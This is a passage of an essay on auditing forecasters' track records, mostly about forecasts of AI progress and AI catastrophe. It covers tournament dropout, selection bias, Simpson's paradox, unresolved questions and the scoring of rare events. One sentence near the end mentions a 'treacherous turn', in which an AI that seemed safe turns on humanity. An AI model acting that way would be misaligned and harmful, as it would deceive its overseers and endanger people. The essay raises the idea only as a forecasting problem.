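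Denrell's further claim that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all is too strong as a general rule. The 41.5% figure describes a single analyst, and the consensus on interest rates and inflation is hard to beat. When most people are wrong in the same direction for years, someone who keeps disagreeing with them may be better informed. Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated AI progress suggests this has happened in AI.

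The useful test of a forecaster is how many of their extreme predictions were wrong. Someone who has predicted every year since 2000 that AGI is imminent will look prophetic in the year it arrives. Looking only at the years when something dramatic happened guarantees that such people seem skilled, because anyone who always predicts drama is right in those years.

### Dropout in forecasting tournaments

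Tournaments keep a list of entrants, so an auditor can count the people who left. The XPT began with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. A footnote in the published paper gives the number who finished all four stages as 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. (*Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the paper's two versions, quotes the footnote.)

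| Group | Started | Finished | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 | 72 | 19% |
| Experts | 80 | 39 | 51% |
| All | 169 | 111 | 34% |

Poor scores can't explain much of this dropout, because hardly any of the questions had resolved when the tournament ended in October 2022. The working paper describes the project as time-consuming, which is probably the main reason people left. The dropout matters if the experts who stayed had different opinions from those who left. Four months of forecasting is an odder commitment for a working scientist than for someone who already forecasts as a hobby, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually worried about catastrophe or unusually open to strange ideas.

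The experts were an unusual group even at the start. About 42% of them said in the tournament's survey that they had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The published paper includes dropouts' forecasts "in relevant analyses", which limits the bias caused by their leaving. But outside reviewers had asked whether the study dealt adequately with dropout, and according to *Deep Analysis*, the published version discusses dropout less than the working paper did.

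In tournaments that score people as they go, dropout is more likely to depend on skill. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that requiring a moderate amount of participation generally made the crowd's combined forecast more accurate, probably because better forecasters tend to be more active. The Good Judgment Project deliberately selected for skill, and Tetlock attributes roughly 10% of its advantage to recruiting and keeping better forecasters. This is sensible for an organiser who wants the best possible forecast, but it misleads readers who take the remaining group's scores as typical of everyone who signed up.

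Analyses of long-running surveys can leave out most participants. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) studied a survey of inflation forecasters that more than 130 people had taken part in, many with long absences. The main analysis used the 16 who had submitted the most forecasts. Its findings also held with a panel of 20, but that is little evidence about the other 110 or so.

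### Who joins the AI debate

Selection begins before anyone makes a forecast, because people choose whether to work on AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to specialise in AGI. ("Optimistic" here refers to how soon AI will arrive, not how well it will go.) If so, experts would predict earlier dates than equally well-informed people chosen at random.

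The evidence came from public predictions made since 2000, with 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from others. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. Other AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field, though AI Impacts calls that comparison less clear because the samples were small. About 70% of the predictions came from the two groups of researchers, so a simple average mostly reflects the views of people who chose to work on AI.

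AI Impacts acknowledges that AGI researchers might expect AI sooner because of their expertise, so it treats the gaps between groups as probable upper limits on the bias. Later events have favoured the experts, since AI has progressed so fast that adding two decades to their dates would probably have made the forecasts worse. A selection effect shows that a group differs from the wider population, but it doesn't show whose forecasts are more accurate.

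People also choose which forecasts to publish. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates get more attention. People who expect AI in ten years worry about it more than people who expect it in a hundred, so they write more about it, and publishers prefer alarming books. People also tend to state beliefs they think others don't share, which favours both very early and very late dates.

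The least obvious reason forecasters go missing is that people who don't expect AI by some date may have no reason to say so. Suppose ten authors each write a book about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the other five have no reason to, so someone collecting predictions will find only the first five. Their median falls in the 2020s, while the median for all ten is about 2050.

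People who collect forecasts can also cause this bias. The technologist Mitchell Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. One dataset recorded the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil and left out Kapor's prediction.

AI Impacts estimated the total size of these biases by comparing public statements with surveys. Surveys should be less biased because people usually agree to take part before seeing the questions. The median predicted date was less than a decade later in surveys than in public statements. This estimate is rough, and surveys have their own selection bias when people volunteer because the subject interests them, as they could for AI Digest's 2025 survey.

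This argument applies to estimates of danger as well as dates. People who think AI might kill everyone have a much stronger reason to become AI safety researchers than people who find the idea silly. A high average estimate of the risk among safety researchers therefore partly reflects who chose the field. It is weak evidence that studying the subject makes people worried, unless somebody recorded their opinions before they started.

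### Panels picked for disagreement

This kind of selection produced the gap between 20% and 0.12% in the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person collaboration, as the organisers intended. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were 11 domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community.

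The concerned group's median was 20%, about 167 times the sceptics' 0.12%, while the ratio between the XPT's two groups was about eight. Unlike the XPT's question, the collaboration's also counted an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. That should have raised everyone's numbers, yet the sceptics' median was only about a third of the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%. Because the collaboration recruited participants for their views, neither group's median describes experts or superforecasters at large, and it would be misleading to report that "experts say 20%".

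The two groups often gave similar forecasts on questions that the organisers had not used for recruitment. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. For the chance of at least one of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group gave 40%.

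Selection may also explain some of the slight convergence between the groups. The concerned median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptical median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. People recruited for extreme answers will tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again, even if nobody persuades them. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention that policymakers and the public gave to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

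Such a panel is good for finding out why people disagree, because it brings together the people who disagree most. It can't show how common each view is.

### Counting the starting population

The first remedy is to find the list of people who started, such as a tournament's entrants, a survey's mailing list or a workshop's attendees. An auditor can then calculate how far the missing people could have moved the median. In the XPT, 17 superforecasters left and 72 finished. If all 17 would have given lower final answers than every finisher, the median for all 89 would be the 28th lowest of the finishers' answers. If all 17 would have given higher answers, it would be the 45th lowest. The median for all 89 therefore lies between the 39th and 62nd percentiles of the finishers' answers, which is a fairly narrow range.

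For the experts, the same calculation gives no limit, because the 41 who left outnumber the 39 who finished. The better check is to compare the first forecasts of those who left with those of the experts who stayed. If the two sets look similar, dropout probably had little effect on the experts' median.

The second remedy is to keep the scores of people who leave, with the date they left, and show them next to everyone else's. These scores need careful reading because people who quit after a bad run were often partly unlucky. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, found that mutual funds that close tend to have had bad luck as well as poor management. Their records therefore make them look worse than they were, and the average fund's measured skill comes out about 1 percentage point a year too low. Including the leavers' unadjusted scores corrects most of the bias in favor of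 those who stayed, but makes the leavers look slightly less skilled than they were.

There is usually no list of entrants for forecasters quoted in the press, so the auditor has to estimate how many others could have been cited, perhaps by counting everyone who published a dated forecast on the same subject in the same year. Even a rough estimate helps, because one excellent record is more likely to be luck if there were ten thousand candidates than if there were a hundred.

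Dropout does little harm when few people leave. Losing the worst 10% in the earlier table shifted the average by only 0.2 standard deviations. Dropout also does less harm when people leave for reasons unrelated to what the study measures, and a loss unrelated to performance is not expected to shift the average at all. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) asked whether machine-learning researchers who stuck to their old topics did worse after deep learning took over. It also checked who had stopped publishing at two leading conferences. They were mostly junior people with few publications, whether or not they had stuck to their topics, so the comparison remained usable even though the sample had become more eminent.

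Selecting forecasters by an early score is also harmless if only their later scores count, as in the Good Judgment Project's test of its superforecasters. The later scores fairly measure the chosen group as long as they include those of anyone who quit along the way.

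## Checking which questions the forecasters answered

A superforecaster's record consists mostly of short-range questions about world affairs, while Christiano's or Kokotajlo's consists of a few claims about AI. Comparing their average scores can rank the worse forecaster higher, even if the auditor has found every prediction and every missing forecaster, because the question mix (the subjects, time spans and difficulty of the questions) can affect a score more than skill does.

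| | Easy questions | Brier score on them | Hard questions | Brier score on them | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.06 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.078 |
| B | 20 | 0.05 | 80 | 0.21 | 0.178 |

B is more accurate than A on both the easy and the hard questions, yet B's overall score is more than twice as bad. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If each had answered 50 easy and 50 hard questions, with their accuracy on each type unchanged, A would have scored 0.15 and B 0.13.

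The ranking flips because moving from easy to hard questions worsens each forecaster's score by at least 0.16, while A and B never differ by more than 0.03 on questions of the same difficulty. B's 0.21 on the hard questions may be as good as anyone could do, since someone who knows that an event has a 30% chance, and says so, expects to score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Murphy (2026) compared real scores of AI forecasting systems in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* and found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation.

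Rethink Priorities found a likely case of Simpson's paradox in 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a public site where people record forecasts. Predictions that resolved within a year had an average Brier score of 0.162, and those that took more than five years averaged 0.140 (lower is better). A similar mix of novice and experienced users answered both, so the long-range questions were probably easier. On any single question, forecasts made further ahead did slightly worse.

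A change in the questions people answer can also hide improvement. PredictionBook's most active users scored 0.153 on their first 50 predictions and slightly worse, 0.156, on their last 50. But the average for all users on those same questions worsened more, from 0.147 to 0.156. The later questions were apparently harder, and the active users had caught up with the average, though their relative gain is small enough to be chance.

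### Choosing what to answer

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project could choose which questions to answer. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) counted about 458,000 forecasts from more than 4,300 people on over 300 questions in the first three years. The average person answered 55 questions a year, and almost 66% of possible forecaster-question pairs had no forecast. Bo and colleagues argue that people pick subjects they know and questions that look easy, which makes their scores overstate their ability. They assumed this rather than measuring it, but forecasters did have an incentive to choose questions that way.

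The project told its forecasters to aim for the lowest average Brier score on the questions they chose. A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts on the questions people answer, but it doesn't encourage them to answer more questions. Forecasters should expect a new question to worsen their average whenever its expected score is worse than that average. Someone averaging 0.10 should therefore skip every event whose chance lies between about 11% and 89%, even if they know the chance exactly.

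Forecasters can raise their average scores by choosing easy questions or familiar subjects, but only choosing easy questions makes them look more skilled than they are. A doctor who forecasts only epidemics may have a real advantage on that subject, and the record is good evidence of how well the doctor will forecast the next epidemic, though not elections. An auditor can tell whether a forecaster chose easy questions or familiar subjects by checking how other people did on the same questions, because if everyone scored well, the questions were easy.

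Low coverage (answering only a small share of the available questions) is also a mild warning sign. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions, and that the number they answer is evidence of their ability beyond the forecasts themselves. PredictionBook has the same pattern. People who made a single prediction had an average Brier score of 0.245, barely better than saying 50%, while those who made more than 100 averaged 0.153. Some of that gap may be survivorship, because people who do badly often stop.

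A forecaster who answers nearly every question has little room to pick the easy ones, so a good average score deserves more trust when coverage is high. There is no list of available questions for public figures who comment on AI, so an auditor can't calculate their coverage.

### What the organisers asked

Organisers and clients choose the questions on which a forecaster can show skill. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the IARPA tournament's questions mostly covered periods of between a month and a year. The organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which removed many of the easiest. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) add that each season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. The tournament therefore tested superforecasters on many questions, but rarely over periods longer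 than a year.

Newer question sets are not much closer to AI risk. Murphy sorted 113 questions from a spring 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems and found 35 on domestic politics, 29 on geopolitics and conflict, and only 6 on science and technology. One of those six was about whether the satellite internet company Starlink would list Lesotho as a country with service. A high score in that category would be very weak evidence that someone understands machine learning.

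ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing AI models with people, takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates the other half from databases. In Murphy's sample of 400, the generated questions included 20 on whether a vaccine for some disease would appear (none did) and 20 on whether violence or unrest in some country would rise tenfold (it never did). Another 40 asked whether a share price would go up, and Murphy's best system did no better than chance on those. A forecaster's average score on such a mixture depends heavily on how many of the questions are nearly certain and how many are close to unpredictable.

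A score that adjusts for difficulty can still change when the pool of questions changes. On market questions, ForecastBench scores each forecaster against the market's accuracy, then converts the result to an index using the average difficulty of all the questions so far. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that the superforecasters' index on these questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts on one day in July 2024. Everyone's index fell because the pool of questions had become about 37% harder by the benchmark's measure.

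The order of forecasters on any one day was unaffected. But anyone who compared the superforecasters' April figure with the leading AI system's August figure of 76.6 would have put the superforecasters well ahead, when the August leaderboard had the AI system ahead by a point.

### Forecasting late

Forecasting gets easier as the outcome approaches. In IARPA's follow-up tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, average accuracy on questions open for at least 12 weeks rose steadily as resolution neared. So two people who answer the same questions can face different levels of difficulty if one answers later.

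Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event doesn't happen. An early forecaster says 30% for the first 50 days and 10% for the rest, scoring 0.09 and then 0.01 per day, for an average of 0.05. A late forecaster joins on day 51, says 10%, and scores 0.01. They gave the same forecast on every day they overlapped, but the late forecaster's score is five times as good.

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, note that the usual Brier score in tournaments has this flaw, because it averages a person's errors only from their first forecast onwards. Some researchers fill in the group's average forecast for the days before someone joined. If the group said 20% during the first 50 days, the late forecaster's score becomes 0.025, which is still half the early forecaster's. Schuler and colleagues say this method only partly solves the problem, because people can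 still gain by letting the group forecast for them.

Their own remedy is to count errors more heavily as a question nears its end, reasoning that a mistake is less excusable when the answer is easier to see. They tried several scoring rules on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament, and superforecasters scored better under this one than under the others. It seems a reasonable way to rank people in a tournament. It suits the AI debate less well, because warnings about AI are most useful early, when this rule gives accuracy the least weight.

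The simplest protection with scattered public predictions is to compare forecasts made at about the same time. Someone who gave a 90% chance of Olympiad gold in the week before the 2025 contest would have a Brier score of 0.01. Christiano scored 0.85, but he forecast more than three years earlier, when AI was much worse at mathematics.

### The pull towards "nothing changes"

Most questions in short-run sets resolve in favour of the status quo, partly because of how people write them and where the topics come from. *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* notes that almost all of the site's yes/no questions are about whether something will happen by a certain date. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, explains that many of the project's questions were about possibilities in the news, and that news coverage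 tempts people to overrate them. Its first piece of advice is to favour the status quo.

One of its examples is a question on whether Marine Le Pen would drop out of the French presidential race before 10 April 2012. The question was natural because her party was reporting trouble collecting the endorsements she needed. But that problem had kept the party's candidate out only once before, in 1981, so the sensible starting point was a low probability.

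The table shows how well this habit does on three sets of questions. The first row comes from Bo and colleagues and leaves out five questions they couldn't classify. The other two rows come from Murphy. The last column is for someone who gave every question a probability equal to the set's actual rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question set | Usual time span | Share where something changed | Brier score for always saying 0% | Brier score for always saying the actual rate |
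|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, 152 questions | 1–12 months | 21% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Metaculus AI tournament, 113 questions | 1–8 weeks | 22% | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| ForecastBench market questions, 200 | 1–5 months | 12% | 0.12 | 0.11 |

It is therefore very easy to beat the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast scores. A forecaster who averages 0.15 does better than always saying "no" would on the Metaculus questions, but worse than it would on ForecastBench's. Skill can still make a large difference, because the market prices on those 200 ForecastBench questions scored about 0.034.

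Favouring the status quo works partly because most people expect too much to happen. On PredictionBook, events happened less often than users forecast, and the gap was wider on questions that took more than a year to resolve. Rethink Priorities fitted a correction to predictions made more than five years ahead, which lowered a 50% forecast to about 32%. The correction was rough, but it suggests that favouring the status quo has some value on forecasts more than a few months ahead.

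The habit of predicting no change fails when something does change, and records built on questions where nothing changed contain little evidence of how well people forecast change. Bo and colleagues fitted a statistical model of forecasters' skill to the Good Judgment Project questions. The model described the forecasts poorly on 7 of the 120 questions where the status quo held, and on 13 of the 32 where it didn't. The poorly described questions also did little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Much of what a tournament record measures may therefore be the ability to recognise when nothing is about to change.

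*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a small example from economics. AI models had to forecast whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% in July 2026, after many meetings with no change. Without access to the news, the models gave a 60–83% chance of no change. With news of the committee's split vote, the governor's guidance and rising inflation, they all gave 30% or less. The bank raised the rate.

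*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, applies the worry to AI. Forecasters who train on short-term questions may learn that things change more slowly than people think, without noticing that this is true only over short periods. Years without a catastrophe don't correct this mistake, because if a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, it takes 50 years on average to happen, and until then people who say 0% will have better records than those who correctly say 2%.

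The few AI forecasts that have resolved fit this pattern. On the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, someone who predicted no change by mid-2025 would have been much closer than *AI 2027* was. But someone who assumed in 2021 that AI would still be unable to win Olympiad gold in 2025, and so gave it a 0% chance, would have the worst possible Brier score, 1. Good short-run forecasters also disagree about AI. Samotsvety expected more transformative change from AI than the superforecasters in the XPT did, so the answer depends partly on which group one asks.

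### Tabulating the record

An auditor can check for most of these problems with one table that has a row for each question and the following columns.

1. The subject. A question should count as being about AI only if the outcome depended on what AI could do or what people did with it.
2. The time span from the forecast to the resolution. Averages for spans under three months, up to a year and over a year should be kept apart.
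3. The date of the forecast, with the share of the question's open period that had already passed and, if possible, what other people were forecasting that day.
4. Whether the status quo held.

If the forecaster chose from a known list, the questions they skipped are also worth checking. If other people averaged 0.10 on the questions this person answered and 0.20 on the rest, this person chose the easier ones, intentionally or not. Statistical models can correct for difficulty more precisely, but a simple table is often enough to show that two records have almost no questions in common.

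The last step is to score an imaginary forecaster who always predicts the status quo on the same questions. AI questions need two such forecasters, one who predicts that performance will stay the same and one who predicts that the recent trend will continue, because AI has improved steadily for years. Someone who beats only the first may have done no more than extrapolate the trend.

This comparison also shows that B forecast better than A. Suppose that 5% of the easy events happen and 30% of the hard ones. Someone who said 0% every time would have an expected Brier score of 0.075 on A's questions and 0.25 on B's. A's score of 0.078 is slightly worse than that baseline, while B's 0.178 is much better.

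## Scoring predictions that have not resolved, and rare events

Some rows in an auditor's table will have no outcome yet. The rows with outcomes are not a fair sample to average, because many questions can resolve early in only one direction.

Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* gives an example with ten five-year questions. Each has a 50% chance of resolving Yes in the first week, and otherwise resolves No at the end of the five years. An optimist predicts 99% on all ten. After that week, five questions have resolved, all Yes, and the optimist looks almost perfect. The table adds a forecaster who correctly predicts 50% on each question and a pessimist who predicts 1%.

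| Forecaster | Brier score after one week (5 questions) | Brier score after five years (10 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist, 99% | 0.0001 | 0.49 |
| Accurate forecaster, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pessimist, 1% | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The optimist and the pessimist are equally bad, but for five years the record puts them at opposite ends of the ranking.

Most records mix short and long questions, which weakens the bias without removing it. Suppose 100 one-year questions and 100 five-year questions open on the same day, and 30% of each set will end in Yes. After two years, the short questions have produced 30 Yes and 70 No. If the Yes outcomes on the long questions come at an even rate, the long questions have produced 12 Yes and 0 No. Yes then accounts for 42 of the 112 resolved questions, or 37.5%, and someone who gives every question 37% looks better than someone who correctly gives 30%. This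 matters because people already lean towards Yes on both Metaculus and PredictionBook, according to *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*.

For its accuracy medals, Metaculus ranks forecasters over periods of one, two, five or ten years. To deal with the problem, it assigns each question to the shortest period that contains both its opening date and its scheduled closing date, and keeps it there even if it closes early. A five-year question that resolves Yes in its first week therefore counts towards the five-year medal, alongside the questions that take all five years to resolve No. Metaculus allows 100 extra days for slow data such as GDP figures, then moves any question still unresolved to a longer period. Assigning questions by scheduled closing date makes the final ranking fair, but a five-year ranking read in its second year would still favour forecasters who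 lean towards Yes.

### Claims about AI dates

With forecasts about AI, the direction of the bias depends on how the forecaster phrased the claim.

| Claim | When it can come true | When it can fail | What an early reading shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X by 2030" | Any time X happens | Only at the end of 2030 | Successes without the failures |
| "No X before 2030" | Only when 2030 begins | Any time X happens | Failures without the successes |

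In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and another sceptic that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033, at odds that imply a 20% chance. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins as soon as official figures show a quarter that meets this threshold. The sceptics can win only when the figures for the last quarter of 2033 come out, in early 2034. If there were 100 independent bets on these terms, with a true chance of 20% and the wins for MacAskill's side spread evenly over time, about 12 would have settled by the end of 2030, all of them against the sceptics.

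The bias reverses when people name different dates. A prediction of a breakthrough in 2026 can be shown to be too early by the end of that year, while a prediction for 2045 can't be shown to be too early until the end of 2045. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded twelve forecasts about 2025 and judged ten of them wrong or probably wrong, nine because they expected too much. Taylor warns that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. The same post lists open predictions with dates as late as 2050, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that AI able to do any human intellectual task is decades away or longer. Ng's view could be proved wrong in any year but can't be confirmed for decades.

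A forecast that failed can also be closer to the truth than one that is still open. One of Taylor's forecasters expected an AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic subjects, by the end of 2025. Taylor reported a high score of 37.2% at that point, so the forecast failed badly. If an AI first reaches 75% in 2027, someone who had named 2035 would have been much further off, yet their forecast would not have failed by the end of 2025. A fair comparison would use the probabilities that both people gave to the same event happening by the same date.

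### Forecasters who settle their own questions early

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions in January 2018 and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. A quarter of the way through that period, he concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that his predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he graded seven more predictions dated 2026 to 2028, six in his own favour and one against.

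Brooks's reasons for grading predictions early are mostly good. He had said, for example, that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. Early grading also corrects some of the bias, since a "no earlier than" claim otherwise enters the record early only if it fails. But Brooks also decides what counts as failure. He has a special category for things that look like what he said would take much longer but aren't what companies had promised. One of his examples is driverless taxis, because remote staff sometimes help them. Someone other than the forecaster should decide both when to grade a prediction early and whether it failed.

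Scott Alexander's bet on AI image generators shows the risk of forecasters scoring their own predictions early. He made a three-year bet in June 2022 and declared victory that September, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). Readers objected, a team of professional data labellers judged that the images were not good enough, and he agreed to wait. In 2025 the official judge ruled that he had won. He was right about where the technology was going, but in 2022 he had judged his own evidence too generously.

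Losers can also distort the record by choosing when to concede. The economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI timelines, that no AI would get As on five of six of Caplan's exams by January 2029. Caplan (2023), in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, reports that GPT-4 earned an A on one of them three months after the bet. He put his chance of winning at 10–15% but did not concede. In March 2023, Barnett conceded a separate bet he had made against rapid AI progress, which was due to end in January 2026. A count of settled bets that spring would have included Barnett's loss but not Caplan's bet, although both men expected to lose.

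### Rare catastrophes

A record of forecasts about a rare catastrophe can mislead even when every question has resolved on time. Suppose the true risk is 2% a year, and each January one forecaster says 2% and another says 0.1%. The chance that nothing happens in twenty years is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. In that case, the forecaster who said 0.1% has the better score, despite underestimating the risk by a factor of twenty.

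The log score shows how slowly the record corrects itself. In a quiet year, the 0.1% forecaster gains a little:

$$\ln 0.999-\ln 0.98\approx 0.0192$$

In a year with a catastrophe, the 2% forecaster gains a lot:

$$\ln 0.02-\ln 0.001\approx 3.00$$

One catastrophe therefore outweighs about 156 quiet years. Catastrophes come once in 50 years on average, so the 2% forecaster should eventually score better, but there is an even chance that the first catastrophe will take more than about 34 years to occur.

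After twenty years without a catastrophe, the 0.1% forecaster ranks above the 2% forecaster, but the record favours the first by a ratio of only (0.999/0.98)²⁰, or about 1.5 to 1. A judge who began with no preference between the two should be about 59% confident in the 0.1% forecaster. If the catastrophe instead comes in the twentieth year, the record favours the 2% forecaster by about 14 to 1.

The Brier score makes the lesson easy to miss because it barely separates one very small probability from another. When the catastrophe happens, the 2% forecaster's lead is only 0.038, about the same as the gap between saying 54% and saying 50% on one ordinary event that happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event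 perfectly but says 50% on the coin flips averages about 0.125. Another forecaster knows only the 5% rate for the rare events but improves their Brier score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15. This forecaster averages about 0.1 and ranks higher. Metaculus says it uses log scores partly because it is interested in consequential, unlikely events.

Pooling many separate risks shortens the time needed to tell which forecaster is more accurate. If the two forecasters gave the same answers on ten independent risks, each with a true chance of 2% a year, the probability that the 0.1% forecaster still led on the log score after twenty years would fall from 67% to about 9%. A record on coups, epidemics and dam failures can therefore show within a reasonable time whether events someone gives a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time, but not whether that person's 2% for an AI catastrophe is right.

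Extinction forecasts don't get even this slow correction, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. Any record that someone can read covers only years without an extinction, so the forecaster who gave the lowest probability always has the best score, whether the true risk was one in a million or one in ten.

Betting solves only part of this problem. Caplan (2017) gives the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky about the end of the world. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, which announces a similar bet with Greg Colburn, Caplan explains that the optimist pays first so that the pessimist can spend the money before the end. This lets a pessimist profit from being right, but the only result anyone could record is a win for Caplan.

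The stakes don't imply a clear probability either. Yudkowsky breaks even at a 50% chance of doom if he values money in 2030 as much as money in 2017, and at about 27% if he discounts later money by 3% a year.

### What an auditor can do with open questions

The safest rule is to score only questions whose scheduled end has passed. Paleka and colleagues recommend a similar rule for testing AI models on past events, including a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed every possible answer. Their example is a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. It could resolve No as soon as she died but Yes only in 2026, so a test run in 2025 should leave it out. They also examined a set of questions that had resolved by January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Anyone who knows that question is in the set can infer that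 the answer is Yes, because it could not have resolved No until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another set.

This rule leaves out a lot of evidence. Dominus found that 57 of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered for ForecastBench in July 2024 had resolved by August 2026. The rule excludes the other 33 for now, along with any of the 57 that resolved early and whose deadline has not yet passed. It also favours short-range questions, which are the least like questions about AI risk. It would leave Caplan's exam bet unscored until 2029, although he expected to lose it within months of making it. An auditor can list such cases separately, with the forecaster's own current estimate.

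Interim milestones recover some of the lost evidence. The best way to use them is to ask forecasters for a probability by each of several dates and score each date as a separate question. Suppose two people both give a 60% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030, but one gives 40% by the end of 2026 and the other gives 5%. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2026, their log scores on that question are −0.51 and −0.05, which provides some evidence about both forecasters before 2030.

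Milestones help only when the two sides disagree about them. If a pessimist and a sceptic both give a 60% chance that an AI will pass some test next year, the result won't favour either forecaster. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that some views about AI can't be proved wrong until a "treacherous turn", when an AI that had seemed safe turns on humanity, and yield no near-term predictions strong enough to bet on. Asking about a risk can also change it, because a high forecast may lead people to take precautions. If no disaster follows, that counts against a forecast that was right when made. A forecaster could instead give a probability that assumes no precautions, but nobody could resolve that question once people had taken some.

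Another option is to score a forecast against what other people later predict. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scored unresolved market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast, on the grounds that crowds move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. Dominus's figures support this over short periods. On 3,175 questions that later resolved, market prices had a Brier score of 0.0843 ten days before forecasts were due and 0.0767 on the due date.

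The method works badly for dissenters. If the crowd says 2% and a forecaster says 20%, the forecaster scores 0.032, while someone who copies the crowd scores a perfect 0. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how far a forecaster beats the crowd, but that requires an outcome. The crowd in 2030 will know little more about extinction by 2100 than today's crowd does, so scoring against it would mostly reward people for agreeing with their peers.

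Reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting another group's forecasts, also can't show which of two disagreeing groups is right, but it can get honest effort out of forecasters when no outcome is available. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, describes an experiment in which people scored this way worked as long and consulted as many sources as people scored on real outcomes. They were slightly less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

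Every other prediction should stay unscored, listed with its date, its probability and the earliest day it could resolve each way. The XPT's questions due in 2030 can be scored when they resolve. In five of his remaining predictions, Brooks says that something will not happen in his lifetime, which he defines as before 2050. Until then those five can be proven wrong but not right, so he shouldn't yet get as much credit for them as for a forecast that has passed its date.

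## Comparing forecasters on shared questions and filling the gaps

After setting aside the open questions, an auditor still has forecasters who answered different sets of resolved questions. Four methods can make their records comparable using only averages. Forecasters A and B from the earlier example are a good test. B was more accurate on both easy and hard questions, but A had the better raw average (0.078 against 0.178) because A answered mostly easy ones. Suppose that their questions overlap as far as possible, with B's 20 easy questions among A's 90 and A's 10 hard ones among B's 80. They then share 30 of the 170 questions that at least one of them answered.

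### Keeping only the shared questions

The simplest method is to keep the questions that everyone answered and average each person's scores on those. If $S$ is the set of shared questions, forecaster $i$ scores

$$\bar B_i=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q\in S}(p_{iq}-o_q)^2$$

where $p_{iq}$ is the forecaster's probability on question $q$ and $o_q$ is the outcome. If A and B do as well on the shared questions as on others of the same difficulty, A averages 0.120 and B averages 0.103. B now leads, but the comparison ignores 70% of each person's forecasts.

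The number of shared questions falls quickly as more forecasters are compared. In the Good Judgment Project, the average forecaster left about two thirds of the questions unanswered. If each forecaster answers a random third of 300 questions, two forecasters will have about 33 questions in common, three will have about 11, and five will have about one.

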